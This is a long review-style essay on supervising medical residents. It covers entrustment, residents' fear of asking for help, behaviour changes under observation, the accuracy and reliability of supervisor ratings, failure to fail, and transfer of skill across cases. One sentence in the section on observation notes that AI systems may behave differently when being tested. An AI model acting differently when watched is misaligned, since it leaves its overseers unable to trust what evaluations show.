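Answers can also depend on how the researcher asks. In a survey of pediatric emergency attendings reported in *Block versus Longitudinal Scheduling of Emergency Medicine Residents' Rotation*, 71 percent wrote that they had no part in deciding which patients residents saw. Residents followed the department's rules and took the next sickest patient who had waited longest. But when the researchers offered a checklist, 71 percent ticked the resident's ability as a factor in that decision, so some attendings must have given both answers.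 The checklist may have reminded them of times they had overridden the rules, or it may have supplied a reason that sounded right.

ICE Blog's *#KeyLIMEpodcast 144* summarizes a study of how residents come to trust interns. In the survey, residents rated the intern's reliability, competence and tendency to make errors as stronger influences on trust than circumstances such as duty hours, but the interview results partly differed.

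Dutch obstetrics and gynecology programs have had a formal entrustment scheme for more than ten years. In theory, a supervisor checks whether the resident already has permission for the activity, but according to *Formal Versus Informal Judgments*, various other factors also affect the decision in practice.

Mayer and colleagues' model separates willingness to take a risk from actually taking it, so it allows for such gaps. A questionnaire can measure willingness, but researchers have to observe supervisors to see whether they take the risk. Kennedy and colleagues did so, which makes their study stronger than one based on interviews alone. But observation, like a retrospective rating, shows what an attending did, not why. Cianciolo and Kegg, in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, noted that researchers knew relatively little about how supervisors use what they observe directly.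 Holzhausen and colleagues call for experiments that change one quality of a trainee and measure the effect on doctors' willingness to trust, as well as for field studies and simulations on the wards.

### The supervisor's disposition and workload

Santen and colleagues concluded that the attending is the "final common pathway". The resident, the patient and the state of the department affect supervision only through how each attending reacts to them. Some attendings would trust a junior resident with a very sick patient, while others wouldn't trust a fourth-year with a much healthier one. One resident called some attendings "ghosts" and said others would "always" be "in your face in the trauma bay".

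A supervisor's willingness to trust is only partly a matter of fixed personality. An attending in the same study said that their last missed diagnosis probably played a huge role in how far they let a resident work things out alone. Experience also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. The Saudi supervisors with more clinical experience trusted more readily, while in Chicago the attendings who had spent less time on the general wards were more willing to accept a resident's suggestions. An inexperienced supervisor may be cautious if she fears blame, but may defer to a resident who knows the ward better than she does.

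None of these studies measures how much of the variation in trust comes from the supervisor. Sterkenburg and colleagues come closest, because their anesthetists disagreed widely about the same six tasks, but measuring it properly would require several supervisors to judge the same trainee on the same case. If the supervisor's share is large, two equally able residents may get very different amounts of practice because they work with different attendings.

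A heavy workload can lead supervisors to give trainees more freedom or less. One attending said that when the emergency department is busy, she gives more freedom to residents she already trusts and a list of orders to those she doesn't. Several supervisors interviewed by Al-Sulaiman and colleagues had too many patients, so they let trainees work alone without trusting them. They felt uneasy about this and called it "fake trust". Kwan and colleagues heard much the same from supervisors in Sydney. We therefore can't infer from a trainee's independence that anyone has judged her ready for it.

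### What trust does to the trainee

For *How supervisor trust affects early residents’ learning and patient care*, Gin, Tsoi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 pediatric residents in San Francisco about their first year on the wards, when senior residents did most of the supervising. Each described one case where the supervisor had trusted them too little, one where the trust was about right, and one where it was too much.

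Residents who got too little trust felt shut out of decisions and lost confidence, like the micromanaged trainees in the review by Wiese and colleagues. Those who got the right amount had a supervisor who was available but left them real decisions to make, and they came to think of the patients as their own. When residents got too much trust, some taught themselves or went to nurses and colleagues for help, and gained confidence if things went well. Others felt alone and worried about their patients' safety. One resident said that it forces you to decide and act, but "you feel like you're learning in the dark".

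The method almost guarantees that the middle course will look good. The residents chose which cases to call optimal and judged for themselves whether a task was beyond their competence. A resident may well remember the trust in a case as appropriate because the case ended well. Showing how much the residents learned would require an independent measure of skill.

Supervisors' early judgments may also be partly self-fulfilling. Attendings give harder cases to residents who impress them on the first night, so those residents get more practice and more chances to impress. Residents who stumble get easier cases and closer supervision, which leaves them less opportunity to show that the attending was wrong.

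## Do trainees let supervisors see what they cannot do?

An attending who supervises from home learns about a patient mainly from the resident, so indirect supervision works only if the resident notices that she needs help and asks for it. If a man's blood pressure is falling and she doesn't know why, she can phone the attending, who can advise her or drive in. Without that call, the patient has only a beginner looking after him.

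Asking for help can count against a resident, because the attending who answers the phone may also rate her at the end of the month. Wiese and colleagues found that supervisors gave trainees who asked for help closer supervision and fewer opportunities, and that frequent requests could damage a trainee's evaluations. This is partly appropriate, since a resident who needs help with every patient isn't ready to work alone. But supervisors also value humility and truthfulness, so a well-judged call can increase their trust, and the resident has to guess beforehand how the attending will react.

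### What residents weigh before they call

After their 2008 study of what supervisors look for, Kennedy and her colleagues published two papers on the trainees' side. All three papers report the same hours of observation and number of in-depth interviews, so they almost certainly use the same fieldwork. We therefore shouldn't count their agreement as independent confirmation.

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving professional credibility*, studied how trainees in three Canadian teaching hospitals decide whether to ask a supervisor for help. They used videotaped scenes in interviews to bring out reasons that people rarely put into words. The 124 participants included 57 residents, 28 medical students and 31 attendings.

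*Preserving professional credibility* describes how trainees decided whether to ask a supervisor for help. They considered how important the question was for the patient and whether a doctor at their level should be able to handle it. They also considered the supervisor's availability and approachability, their own skill, their desire for independence, and how the request might affect their evaluation. They believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. To protect it, they built a case for the importance of the request, saved questions for a good moment, made a plan before asking, and chose carefully whom to ask.

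Suppose an intern isn't sure whether to give a patient more fluid. She waits until the attending is on the ward anyway, reports that the patient is passing less urine, proposes half a liter and asks whether the attending agrees. The plan sounds sensible, but the attending doesn't learn that it came from a nurse or that the intern had been worrying about the patient for three hours. Much of this is good practice, because making a plan forces the intern to think and saves the attending time. But the patient has waited, and the attending now overestimates the intern's judgment.

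*It's a Cultural Expectation* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) examines why trainees feel pressure to work independently. Participants attributed this pressure partly to heavy workloads and constant evaluation, and partly to trainees' wish to count as real doctors, whom they saw as autonomous high achievers. A friendlier supervisor would therefore remove only some of the pressure.

Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues found much the same in *An act of performance*, for which they interviewed 18 junior and senior residents in Amsterdam in 2019. Some residents disliked the term "help-seeking" or said they never asked for help, so the interviewer began by asking about "checking" and "consulting". The residents described asking for help as a performance that could raise or lower their assessments. One said that asking people who also assess you "immediately creates a risk". Juniors wanted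 reassurance that they had decided correctly, while seniors feared a lasting reputation for indecision. Residents, especially juniors, tried out their questions on others first, for example by asking a nurse or another resident whether an electrocardiogram looked abnormal enough to justify calling the supervisor.

These residents put patient safety first and said that not asking had never compromised it. Jansen and colleagues aren't sure this is true, and the residents can't easily know, because the harm may appear only after they have gone home. Most Dutch programs routinely use entrustable professional activities, so a formal scheme for granting independence evidently doesn't remove the fear of asking. Jansen and colleagues suspect competency frameworks contribute to this fear by emphasizing measured outcomes.

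Doctors who don't yet have a specialty training place may risk more by letting supervisors see what they cannot do. In *Exploring Junior Residents' Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping*, junior residents worried that asking certain supervisors for support could keep them from getting a training place. Some described supervisors gossiping about residents' performance.

Residents are guarded with supervisors even when nobody could be expected to know the answer. Blissett, Skinner and colleagues (2024), in *How do residents respond to uncertainty with peers and supervisors*, put 14 senior residents in cardiology and obstetrics through simulated emergencies involving pregnant women with heart disease. They wrote the cases so that the diagnosis and treatment were open to argument. Afterwards, the residents said they were comfortable telling other residents they didn't know something,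 but feared that supervisors would judge them, trust them less or give them less independence. The researchers analyzed only the discussions after the simulations, so the study shows how residents talk about uncertainty rather than how they behaved. Specialists in heart disease and pregnancy led those discussions, so the residents may have been guarded there too.

Too much trust can also make it harder to ask for help. The San Francisco residents who told Gin and colleagues that supervisors had trusted them too much also described obstacles to asking for or getting help, such as poor communication and overwork. A supervisor who gives residents more independence than they can handle may therefore hear less about how they are coping.

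### Choosing what the assessor sees

Impression management is psychologists' term for the effort to control what others think of us. In residency, it affects which questions reach the attending and which work gets rated. *Driving lesson or driving test?* (Brand, Jaarsma and van der Vleuten, 2020) draws on earlier studies to describe residents who ask for feedback only on tasks they think they did well and use the favorable comments to improve their portfolios. If a resident picked most of the 15 observed visits a committee has on file, the file shows her best work rather than her usual work.

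Leaving the choice to them would solve this, but supervisors may not want it. In *Assessing the quality of feedback to general internal medicine residents*, most residents thought supervisors should start the assessments. The residents were uncomfortable requesting one that might go badly, especially from someone they barely knew. The supervisors thought the residents should start them, although some feared that residents would seek out assessors who gave only positive feedback.

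A resident has less control when an attending walks in and watches, but she can still change how she works. LaDonna, Hatala and colleagues (2017) interviewed 22 trainees at two Canadian universities for *Staging a performance*, and many believed they did change how they worked when observed. Most thought observation was valuable, but they treated it as a test. With a supervisor in the room, they switched to a "textbook" approach, asking questions they considered irrelevant and performing parts of the chest examination that they normally skipped. They also became more formal. One resident, who might swear mildly with a suicidal 18-year-old to build rapport, would not do so in front of unfamiliar observers.

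Other trainees became worse at their work, feeling scatterbrained and forgetting steps they knew well. One described taking a "terrible" history because they didn't know whether the supervisor was there to watch or to run the consultation.

Observation can therefore make a resident look both more thorough and less skilled than she usually is. An attending can't correct for this by marking everyone up or down a little, because she doesn't know which effect is stronger in a given resident. She can still learn from watching a resident examine a chest well that the resident is able to do it, but not that the resident will do it at four in the morning with six patients waiting. People who test AI systems have the same concern, since a system may behave differently when it is being tested.

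LaDonna and colleagues acknowledge that the trainees may be wrong about how much they change when observed. They cite studies from outside residency of the observer effect, also called the Hawthorne effect. In those studies, clinicians followed hand hygiene rules and practice recommendations more closely when they knew they were being studied. They also changed how they diagnosed and prescribed, even when the observer tried to be unobtrusive.

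Every doctor knows how to clean her hands, so if she does it more often when someone is watching, the difference must come from effort or attention, not skill. By analogy, an attending who judges a resident's conscientiousness by watching her will probably overrate it. The hand hygiene finding is much weaker evidence about whether observation hides a lack of skill, since a resident who can't recognize sepsis still can't when she is being watched. It also doesn't show how much worse patients fare when nobody is watching.

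### Three reasons for not calling

Imagine three residents in different hospitals, each looking after a patient whose pneumonia gets worse after midnight. None of them phones the attending. Dr. Adams doesn't realize how sick her patient is. Dr. Baker knows the case is beyond her but fears a bad rating. Dr. Clark has correctly changed the antibiotics, plans to check the patient again in half an hour, and sees no reason to wake anyone. In the morning, each attending finds a sick patient and no record of a call.

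Dr. Adams can't report a gap she doesn't know about, however honest she is. Residents often have little to check their self-assessments against. Those who spoke to LaDonna and colleagues tended to assume that if nobody observed them, they must be competent. One feared reaching the end of training before anyone noticed that she had been doing something wrong. *Beyond receiving*, a review of research on how residents use feedback, found no studies of how accurately they assess themselves. One study in the review suggested that they may lack the experience to judge their own work with confidence. An attending who asks "Are you comfortable with this?" is relying on a judgment the resident may not be able to make.

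Dr. Baker, who made the judgment correctly but concealed it, is the resident whom a supervisor's reactions can most easily change. Wiese and colleagues found that trainees asked less when supervisors were intolerant, mentioned how busy they were, or complained about earlier calls, though this may apply only when the need to call isn't obvious. A resident in Amsterdam described a supervisor who arrived holding a sandwich and said they had 25 minutes for eight patients.

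Dr. Clark may have done nothing wrong. Trainees worry that waking a supervisor will make her less effective the next day, which is bad for other patients. The attending isn't always the best person to ask, either. One of the Amsterdam residents took questions about ultrasound to a fellow resident who was better at it than the supervisor. But residents can overestimate how much they are disturbing people. In *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum*, some pediatric residents hesitated to ask busy senior doctors for feedback or an assessment. The supervisors all rejected that concern and wanted residents to approach them more often.

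The attending can learn something by asking each resident what she thought was happening and when she considered calling. Dr. Adams will probably describe the patient wrongly. But Dr. Baker can give much the same account as Dr. Clark once she knows how the night turned out, so the attending also needs to know what the nurses remember and when the resident ordered tests. The attending needs to tell the three apart because more teaching about pneumonia would help Dr. Adams but not Dr. Baker, and closer supervision would punish Dr. Clark for good judgment.

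### Call triggers

A program can list events that always require a call, such as a transfer to intensive care, so that residents don't have to decide whether to call for those events. The ACGME already requires programs to define such events. The list protects Dr. Baker because a call that everyone must make reveals nothing about her ability. Dr. Clark also knows from the list that the attending has agreed to be interrupted. The list helps Dr. Adams only if she can recognize the event. She missed the diagnosis of sepsis, so "call if the patient has sepsis" would not have helped her, but she could follow "call if the patient needs more than four liters of oxygen" just by reading a dial.

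Wiese and colleagues found that clear communication about when to call encourages trainees to seek support. This supports the idea behind call triggers, but their review is largely qualitative, so we can't tell from it how many late calls the triggers prevent. If a long list of triggers leads to a dozen unnecessary calls a night, attendings may also start to sound irritated by the necessary ones.

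Supervisors could at least tell residents what they expect. The Amsterdam residents said such conversations were very rare and that they learned each supervisor's preferences from nurses and other residents. An attending quoted in *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment* remembers being overwhelmed at night as a trainee and not knowing when to ask for help, and now tries especially hard to seem approachable.

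### Separating coaching from grading

Brand and colleagues compare feedback to a driving lesson and formal assessment to a driving test. A learner welcomes correction during a lesson but mostly wants to look good during the test. Brand and colleagues want supervisors to make clear which one is taking place, and to use feedback forms without an overall grade. When a form mixes the two, they encourage supervisors to disobey it and fill in only the part that suits the agreed purpose.

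In most programs, though, the instructor is also the examiner. Brand and colleagues concede this and accept that a program will use everything it learns about a resident to judge her progress. An attending also has to decide how closely to supervise a resident that night. If a coaching session shows that the resident can't recognize shock, the attending can't responsibly ignore it, even if the program keeps coaching notes out of the committee's file.

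The evidence for separation is limited. Brand and colleagues report good experiences with their metaphor in courses for supervisors, but say researchers still need to test whether it changes how supervisors give feedback. LaDonna and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of British Columbia that made observation routine, played down assessment and told everyone that the purpose was coaching. They call the pilot promising, but warn that overburdened doctors may struggle to find the time.

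### Making observation ordinary

Observing residents more often might also make them less guarded. In the interviews by LaDonna and colleagues, residents who were used to being observed found it less upsetting than those who were new to it. Keeping up a performance is also harder for a month than for ten minutes, and one bad morning matters less when a program has many observations. But LaDonna and colleagues call for better evidence on how often, and for how long, residents must be observed before they get used to it.

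Telling residents that an observation is low-stakes won't make them believe it. Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017), in *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, call direct observation a key assessment strategy in competency-based education. Programs that adopt it may therefore watch residents more often in order to assess them, and being assessed is what makes residents guarded. The American Board of Surgery's microassessments are short, but a surgical resident who needs entrustment decisions for certification may well treat each one as a test.

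Supervisors can make it easier for trainees to admit doubt by admitting their own. Residents in Blissett and colleagues' study valued this highly, and Kennedy and colleagues suggested involving trainees when their supervisors ask for help. Neither study tested whether residents would then call for help sooner.

Programs could also rely more on people other than doctors. LaDonna and colleagues' trainees felt that they behaved more naturally when the observer wasn't a physician. Nurses also hear many of the questions that residents are afraid to ask an attending, so a competency committee would learn a lot from nurses. But the Amsterdam residents found nurses easier to ask partly because nurses had no role in their formal assessments. If a program starts using what nurses hear to grade residents, they may stop asking nurses too.

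## How accurately do supervisors judge trainees, and why do they seldom fail one?

Even when a resident hides nothing, the attending may misjudge her. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know what the resident actually did, so some have shown attendings a recording of a resident with a patient and checked what the attendings reported.

Herbers, Noel and colleagues (1989), in *How accurate are faculty evaluations of clinical competence*, filmed a simulated examination in which a resident displayed planned strengths and mistakes, and showed it to 32 internists at a university hospital. On an open-ended form, the internists mentioned very few of these. Their answers to specific questions then showed that they had noticed many of the errors but not written them down. Half of the internists rated the resident marginal, a quarter failed him and a quarter found him satisfactory.

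Noel, Herbers and colleagues (1992) followed this with a randomized trial of 203 internists at 12 hospitals, reported in *How well do internal medicine faculty members evaluate the clinical skills of residents*. Each internist watched one of two residents examine a new patient. Those given an open-ended form recorded 30 percent of the resident's strengths and weaknesses, while those given a structured form, which prompted them for particular observations, recorded 60 percent or more. Some also watched a videotape on how to evaluate residents, but it didn't make them more accurate.

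The internists still disagreed about how good the residents were. Thirty-one percent rated one resident unsatisfactory or marginal, and 69 percent rated him satisfactory or superior. For the other resident, the figures were 48 and 52 percent, so a program that asked only one internist about him had a nearly even chance of getting either judgment. The structured form helped the internists notice more, but they didn't agree on how much each mistake mattered.

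Judging a resident from a videotape is an artificial test of an attending's accuracy. On a ward, the attending can ask the resident a question or watch her again the next day, which should improve accuracy, but having other patients to think about should reduce it.

### Why attendings disagree

According to the *Guidelines* on direct observation that Kogan, Hatala and colleagues published in 2017, observers attend to different parts of an encounter and apply different standards. Their standards come from their own training and practice, and recent experiences and first impressions also influence their judgments. For example, an attending who teaches communication may mark a resident down for interrupting the patient, while a cardiologist may hardly notice the interruption but mark her down for listening to the heart through a gown. Observers easily recognize outstanding and terrible performances,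 but they find it much harder to judge those in between, where most decisions about supervision have to be made.

Hearing about a trainee beforehand may affect supervisors' ratings less than one would expect. *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters* describes an experiment in which 57 Canadian doctors rated five videos of the same resident. Some had first received a favorable report about the resident, some an unfavorable one and some none. The reports had no significant effect on the entrustment ratings overall. However, with only 19 doctors in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

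*Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement is legitimate, because supervisors are experts who notice different things. That is a good reason to give a resident feedback from several people, but it doesn't help much when a committee must decide whether she can work alone, because the committee has to choose one view over the others.

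### Do ratings match tested skill?

*Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* (Basehore, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 4,217 evaluations of 353 medical students. Preceptors, the doctors who supervise students, rated each student's skills and how much supervision the student needed. Across all clinical rotations, the correlation between the two ratings was between 0.70 and 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the same preceptor gave both ratings on the same form, so the study mostly shows that each preceptor's two ratings were consistent with each other.

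A better way to measure accuracy is to compare supervisors' judgments with a separate test. In *A Pilot Study of the Generalizability of Preclinical Entrustment*, three faculty members watched 18 students examine three standardized patients (actors trained to portray an illness). The faculty's entrustment scores correlated with the students' checklist scores at 0.44 when the faculty member knew the student and 0.16 when they didn't.

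Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, put 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants from neurological intensive care units through two simulated emergencies. Physician supervisors' entrustment ratings correlated with performance at 0.57. Ratings by senior nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who assessed only 17 of the participants, did not correlate with performance. The 0.57 may be too high, because the people who scored the videos of the simulations had also given entrustment ratings. The physicians' ratings correlated much more strongly with months of experience, at 0.85, so the physicians may partly have been rating seniority.

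The same study also shows that a long rating form can add little. Supervisors and participants rated 21 activities, from managing an airway to talking to families, and the ratings rose and fell almost together, with an internal consistency of 0.987 out of 1. People who are good at one of these activities may be good at all of them, or raters may form one general impression and score every activity by it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

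### How many ratings does a program need?

Attendings' ratings of the residents in a program vary partly because some residents are better than others, and partly because some attendings are stricter, some cases are harder and everyone has bad days. The reliability of a rating is the share of this variation that comes from real differences among the residents.

A program can raise reliability by averaging. The differences among residents remain in the average, while strict and lenient attendings, or hard and easy cases, tend to cancel out. If one rating has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of the average of *n* ratings:

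*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose differences among residents account for 10 percent of the variation, so *r* is 0.10. With 21 ratings, *R* is 2.1 divided by 3, or 0.70, a common minimum for acceptable reliability. Reaching 0.80 takes 36 ratings. To get 21 ratings for each of the 18 activities on the surgery board's list, a surgical program would need 378 for every resident, or about three every two weeks for five years.

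The formula holds only if the errors are independent. If one lenient attending supplies all 21 ratings, her leniency doesn't cancel out. The ratings must also come from different cases, because performance on one case predicts performance on another only weakly.

Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues (2024), in *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions*, examined 53,565 assessments of medical students at seven institutions. In 59 of their 77 analyses, differences among students accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in ratings. The median number of observations needed to exceed a reliability of 0.70 was 60, which implies a reliability of about 0.04 for a single observation. They concluded that such ratings may be useful for feedback but don't consistently justify a high-stakes decision. However, students in the same year probably differ less than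 residents in different years, and measured reliability is lower when the people rated are alike, even if the raters are equally good.

High reliability doesn't make a rating accurate. If every attending overlooks the same mistake, their average will be very stable and wrong.

### Asking whether the supervisor could leave the room

Some researchers have tried to get better ratings by asking supervisors how closely they needed to supervise a trainee. Weller, Misur and colleagues (2014), in *Can I leave the theatre*, studied 338 short observed assessments of trainee anesthetists in which supervisors gave both conventional scores and supervision scores for the case. The supervision scores were much more reliable than conventional scores had been in earlier studies. The researchers also corrected for difficulty, because a trainee who needs help with a complicated heart operation may be doing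 better than one who needs it for a hernia, and this made the supervision scores more reliable still. These scores were also less lenient and identified several trainees who were performing below expectations.

The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists uses questions of this kind. One step on the scale in its *Mini-CEX form* is being comfortable leaving the trainee for a brief coffee break. *Making robust assessments of specialist trainees' workplace performance* (Weller, Castanelli and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 7,808 assessments from the training program of the college, which funded the study. After adjustment for the supervision a trainee at that stage would normally need, nine assessments gave a reliability above 0.80. This implies a reliability of about 0.31 for a single adjusted rating, several times the typical figure for students. Three percent of trainees had average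 scores below the expected standard.

Ryan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of scale didn't consistently improve reliability. One possible reason is that an anesthetist decides every working day whether she can leave the room, whereas a student's preceptor rarely has to decide whether to leave the student alone.

Asking raters how much supervision a trainee needs doesn't stop them from being generous, either. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, supervisors' ratings clustered near the top of a nine-point scale, averaging 6.8, while the trainees' ratings of themselves averaged 6.1. *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* reports an average rating of 4.72 for trainee pathologists who examined tissue while the patient was still in surgery. The highest score anyone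 gave was 5. A committee that saw only the averages would have missed that on 17 of 73 occasions the form also recorded that the trainee was not ready to do the procedure safely alone.

### Failure to fail

A supervisor may also recognize that a trainee is below standard and pass her anyway, which educators call "failure to fail." Nobody can count these cases from evaluation forms, because a rating of "satisfactory" looks the same whether or not the supervisor believed it.

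An attending might decide in the last week of a month-long rotation that a resident is unsafe. She remembers a missed case of sepsis and two muddled handovers, but she wrote nothing down at the time, and the resident's earlier evaluations are all good. If she fails him and he appeals, she will have to defend her judgment from memory. The program may have no plan for helping a weak resident, in which case a failing grade would hurt him without making him safer. She also likes him, knows that he has a new baby and $300,000 in debt, and will hand him over to another supervisor on Monday.

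An attending who passes a weak resident faces no consequences that day. The next attending sees another good evaluation in the file and finds it harder to fail the resident. If 12 attendings in a row, for these reasons, pass a resident they wouldn't let treat their own children, the competency committee gets 12 satisfactory reports.

The attending also has good reason to hesitate, because she may be wrong. Suppose that 3 percent of residents are below standard, and that an attending recognizes 80 percent of them but wrongly doubts 10 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 residents, she would doubt 24 who are below standard and 97 who are not, so about four out of five of her doubts would be mistaken. If a second, equally accurate attending independently doubted the same resident, they would be right about two times in three. If a third did too, they would be right more than nine times in ten.

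These error rates are invented, and real attendings probably make some of the same errors. But the example shows why a program shouldn't dismiss a resident because of one bad report, and why it needs attendings to report their doubts even when they aren't sure. If they wait until they are certain, the program won't have the evidence it needs to become certain.

### Ratings by sex and ethnoracial group

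Attendings may misjudge some groups of residents more than others. Kakara Anderson, West and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, collected the ratings that competency committees gave residents at 15 programs over three academic years. Of the 803 residents, 475 reported their sex and ethnoracial group. The researchers analyzed ratings on milestones and five EPAs, and combined Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander residents into one group, "underrepresented in medicine".

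Most comparisons showed no significant difference. Men and women took about equally long to reach each supervision level, and no group was significantly slower to reach levels 3 or 4 when the researchers averaged the EPAs. The exceptions were these:

- Asian residents differed significantly in the time they took to reach level 5. The coefficient was negative for Asian residents overall (−0.72) and positive for Asian women (0.68), so the result doesn't amount to one delay for the whole group.
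- On leading a team, Asian men began ahead of white men (3.24 against 1.58 on an eight-point scale) but finished behind them (7.05 against 8.46).
- On patient handovers, underrepresented women finished at 6.53 and white men at 7.71.
- On milestones, underrepresented residents scored 0.43 points lower than white residents in communication, and Asian residents 0.32 lower in working within the health system, both on a nine-point scale.

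Kakara Anderson and colleagues attribute these differences to inequitable assessment, not performance. They may be right, but the study can't establish this because it has no independent measure of how well the residents performed. The differences could come from biased attendings, unequal teaching or access to cases, real differences in performance, or chance. The researchers ran 17 models without correcting for the number of tests, and at most 28 of the residents were Asian men. The estimate of 8.46 for white men is above the top of the scale, so the exact size of that gap means little.

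The many null results don't show that the ratings were fair. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between men and women only if one sex reached a level at about 1.66 times the rate of the other. Committees may also have corrected biased ratings before the researchers saw them. A more direct test would compare ratings of videos in which actors of different sexes and ethnicities perform the same script.

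### Can programs judge residents better?

There is limited evidence on training raters, which seems the obvious remedy. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) found only 14 prospective studies of its effect on doctors' ratings. *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment* (Kogan, Dine and colleagues, 2023) reports a later randomized trial in which doctors received a training session followed by online lessons. Afterwards, 58.1 percent of the trained doctors' entrustment ratings of scripted videos were correct, compared with 49.7 percent in the control group. The trained doctors made more accurate comments but also more inaccurate ones, and some became too strict. In a smaller trial, described in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Weitz and colleagues, 2014), a 90-minute workshop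 made raters stricter but no more accurate.

What raters learn from videos may not carry over to the workplace. In *Development of workplace-based assessments of non-technical skills in anaesthesia*, Crossingham, Sice and colleagues measured agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.79 in a video training exercise but 0.14 in the operating room.

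A program can correct for attendings' scoring habits instead of trying to change them. *Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency* describes how the University of Cincinnati's internal medicine residency does this. The program calculates the score it would expect from a given assessor, rotation and time of year, then compares the resident's actual score with it. If an attending gives almost everyone a 5, a 4 from her becomes a warning. But the method compares residents with one another, so if every attending is too generous, the expected score is also too high, and a whole class of unready residents will look normal.

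Competency committees can combine the views of many attendings, and no single attending has to take the blame for an unwelcome decision. Kakara Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that committees adjust scores by consensus and use members' personal knowledge of residents, including undocumented information. This means a committee can consider concerns that an attending was reluctant to write down, but also rumors that the resident never gets to answer.

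Independent examiners don't have to work with the resident afterwards, so they should find it easier to fail her. The University of Iowa tested 230 new interns at six stations during orientation, and *Psychometric Properties of Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (2025) analyzed the three stations where both a simulated patient and a faculty member rated the intern. The program would have needed 12 such cases to reach a reliability of 0.76. Twelve stations are expensive but feasible. An intern can finish them in a day, whereas a program may take months to collect as many ratings on the wards. But interns who know they are being tested may perform for the examiner, as trainees described doing in the study by LaDonna and colleagues.

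## Does performance in training predict performance elsewhere and later?

With enough ratings, a program can tell its stronger residents from its weaker ones. But its attendings have seen each resident treat only some kinds of patients, in a few hospitals, for a few years. After graduation, residents will treat different patients, often somewhere else, for perhaps 30 years. When a program graduates residents, it assumes their performance will carry over. Educators call this transfer, and it can fail from one patient to the next, from one hospital to another, and from residency to later practice.

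### From one patient to the next

In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka tried to find out how expert doctors reach a diagnosis, so that medical schools could teach the method. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes how researchers of that period watched doctors and students with standardized patients and had them think aloud. The doctors guessed early at one or a few diagnoses, then looked for information to confirm or rule them out. The students did the same, but the experts made better guesses.

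Researchers also found that a doctor's diagnostic performance on one case did not predict her performance on another. This finding, called case specificity, undermined the idea of a general problem-solving skill, because a doctor with such a skill should do better than her colleagues on most cases. Knowledge of particular diseases explains the uneven results better. A doctor who has seen 50 heart attacks and two cases of meningitis will make good guesses about the cause of chest pain and poor ones about the cause of a stiff neck. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* cites several reviews that came to this view.

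Educators were slow to give up the idea of a general problem-solving skill. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* reports that Christine McGuire complained in 1985 that professional evaluators were still pursuing "that chimera" even though many studies had all reported the same result. Elstein himself turned against the theory in 2002.

*Clinical Reasoning* calls case specificity the most reproducible result in the field and adds that doctors are inconsistent even on problems with the same diagnosis. Knowledge of the disease can't fully explain this, because a doctor who recognizes one heart attack ought to recognize the next. How the patient tells the story, the setting and luck must also matter.

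In the University of Iowa's test of new interns, performance on one station only weakly predicts performance on another. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the test's reliability implies a correlation of about 0.21 between scores on any two stations. If scores follow a bell curve, an intern in the top half on one station has about a 57 percent chance of being in the top half on another, compared with 50 percent if the scores were unrelated.

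Doctors may still differ in general ability, and averaging their performance over many varied patients can reveal those differences. But case specificity is a reason to doubt that a course in critical thinking will make a resident good with all patients.

Some parts of a doctor's work may vary less from case to case than diagnosis does. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* compared how often particular problems occurred in three test cases. Seven of 14 problems with interviewing were more common in some cases than in others, while problems with the physical examination and with professionalism were about equally common in all three. The researchers took this as a sign that skill in those two areas is more uniform. But they did not compare whether the same students repeated a problem, so rudeness, for example, could be equally common in all three cases even if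 different students were rude in each. They also chose encounters that students had failed.

### From one operation to another

Surgeons repeat the same operation hundreds of times, so we might expect their performance to be steadier. John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of a laparoscopic gastric bypass. In this operation, the surgeon works through keyhole incisions to make a small pouch from the stomach and join it to the bowel. According to the abstract that The Incidental Economist reprinted, at least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing whose it was. The researchers compared the ratings with complications in a registry of 10,343 patients.

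Low-rated surgeons had complications in 14.5 percent of patients, compared with 5.2 percent for high-rated surgeons, according to UTMB, a medical school in Texas. Sharma reports in *Better Surgeons Get Better Results* that low-rated surgeons took 137 minutes to operate, compared with 98 for high-rated surgeons, and that 3.4 percent of their patients had another operation, compared with 1.6 percent.

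The surgeons chose their own videos, as residents often choose which of their visits an attending sees, but the differences in skill were still visible. This fits the idea that skill is harder to fake for an hour than diligence. Skill alone may not have caused the differences in complications, though. The study covered 20 volunteers, and the high-rated surgeons may also have had more practice or better teams. The study also didn't follow anyone from training into practice, because its participants were practicing surgeons who already did the operation routinely.

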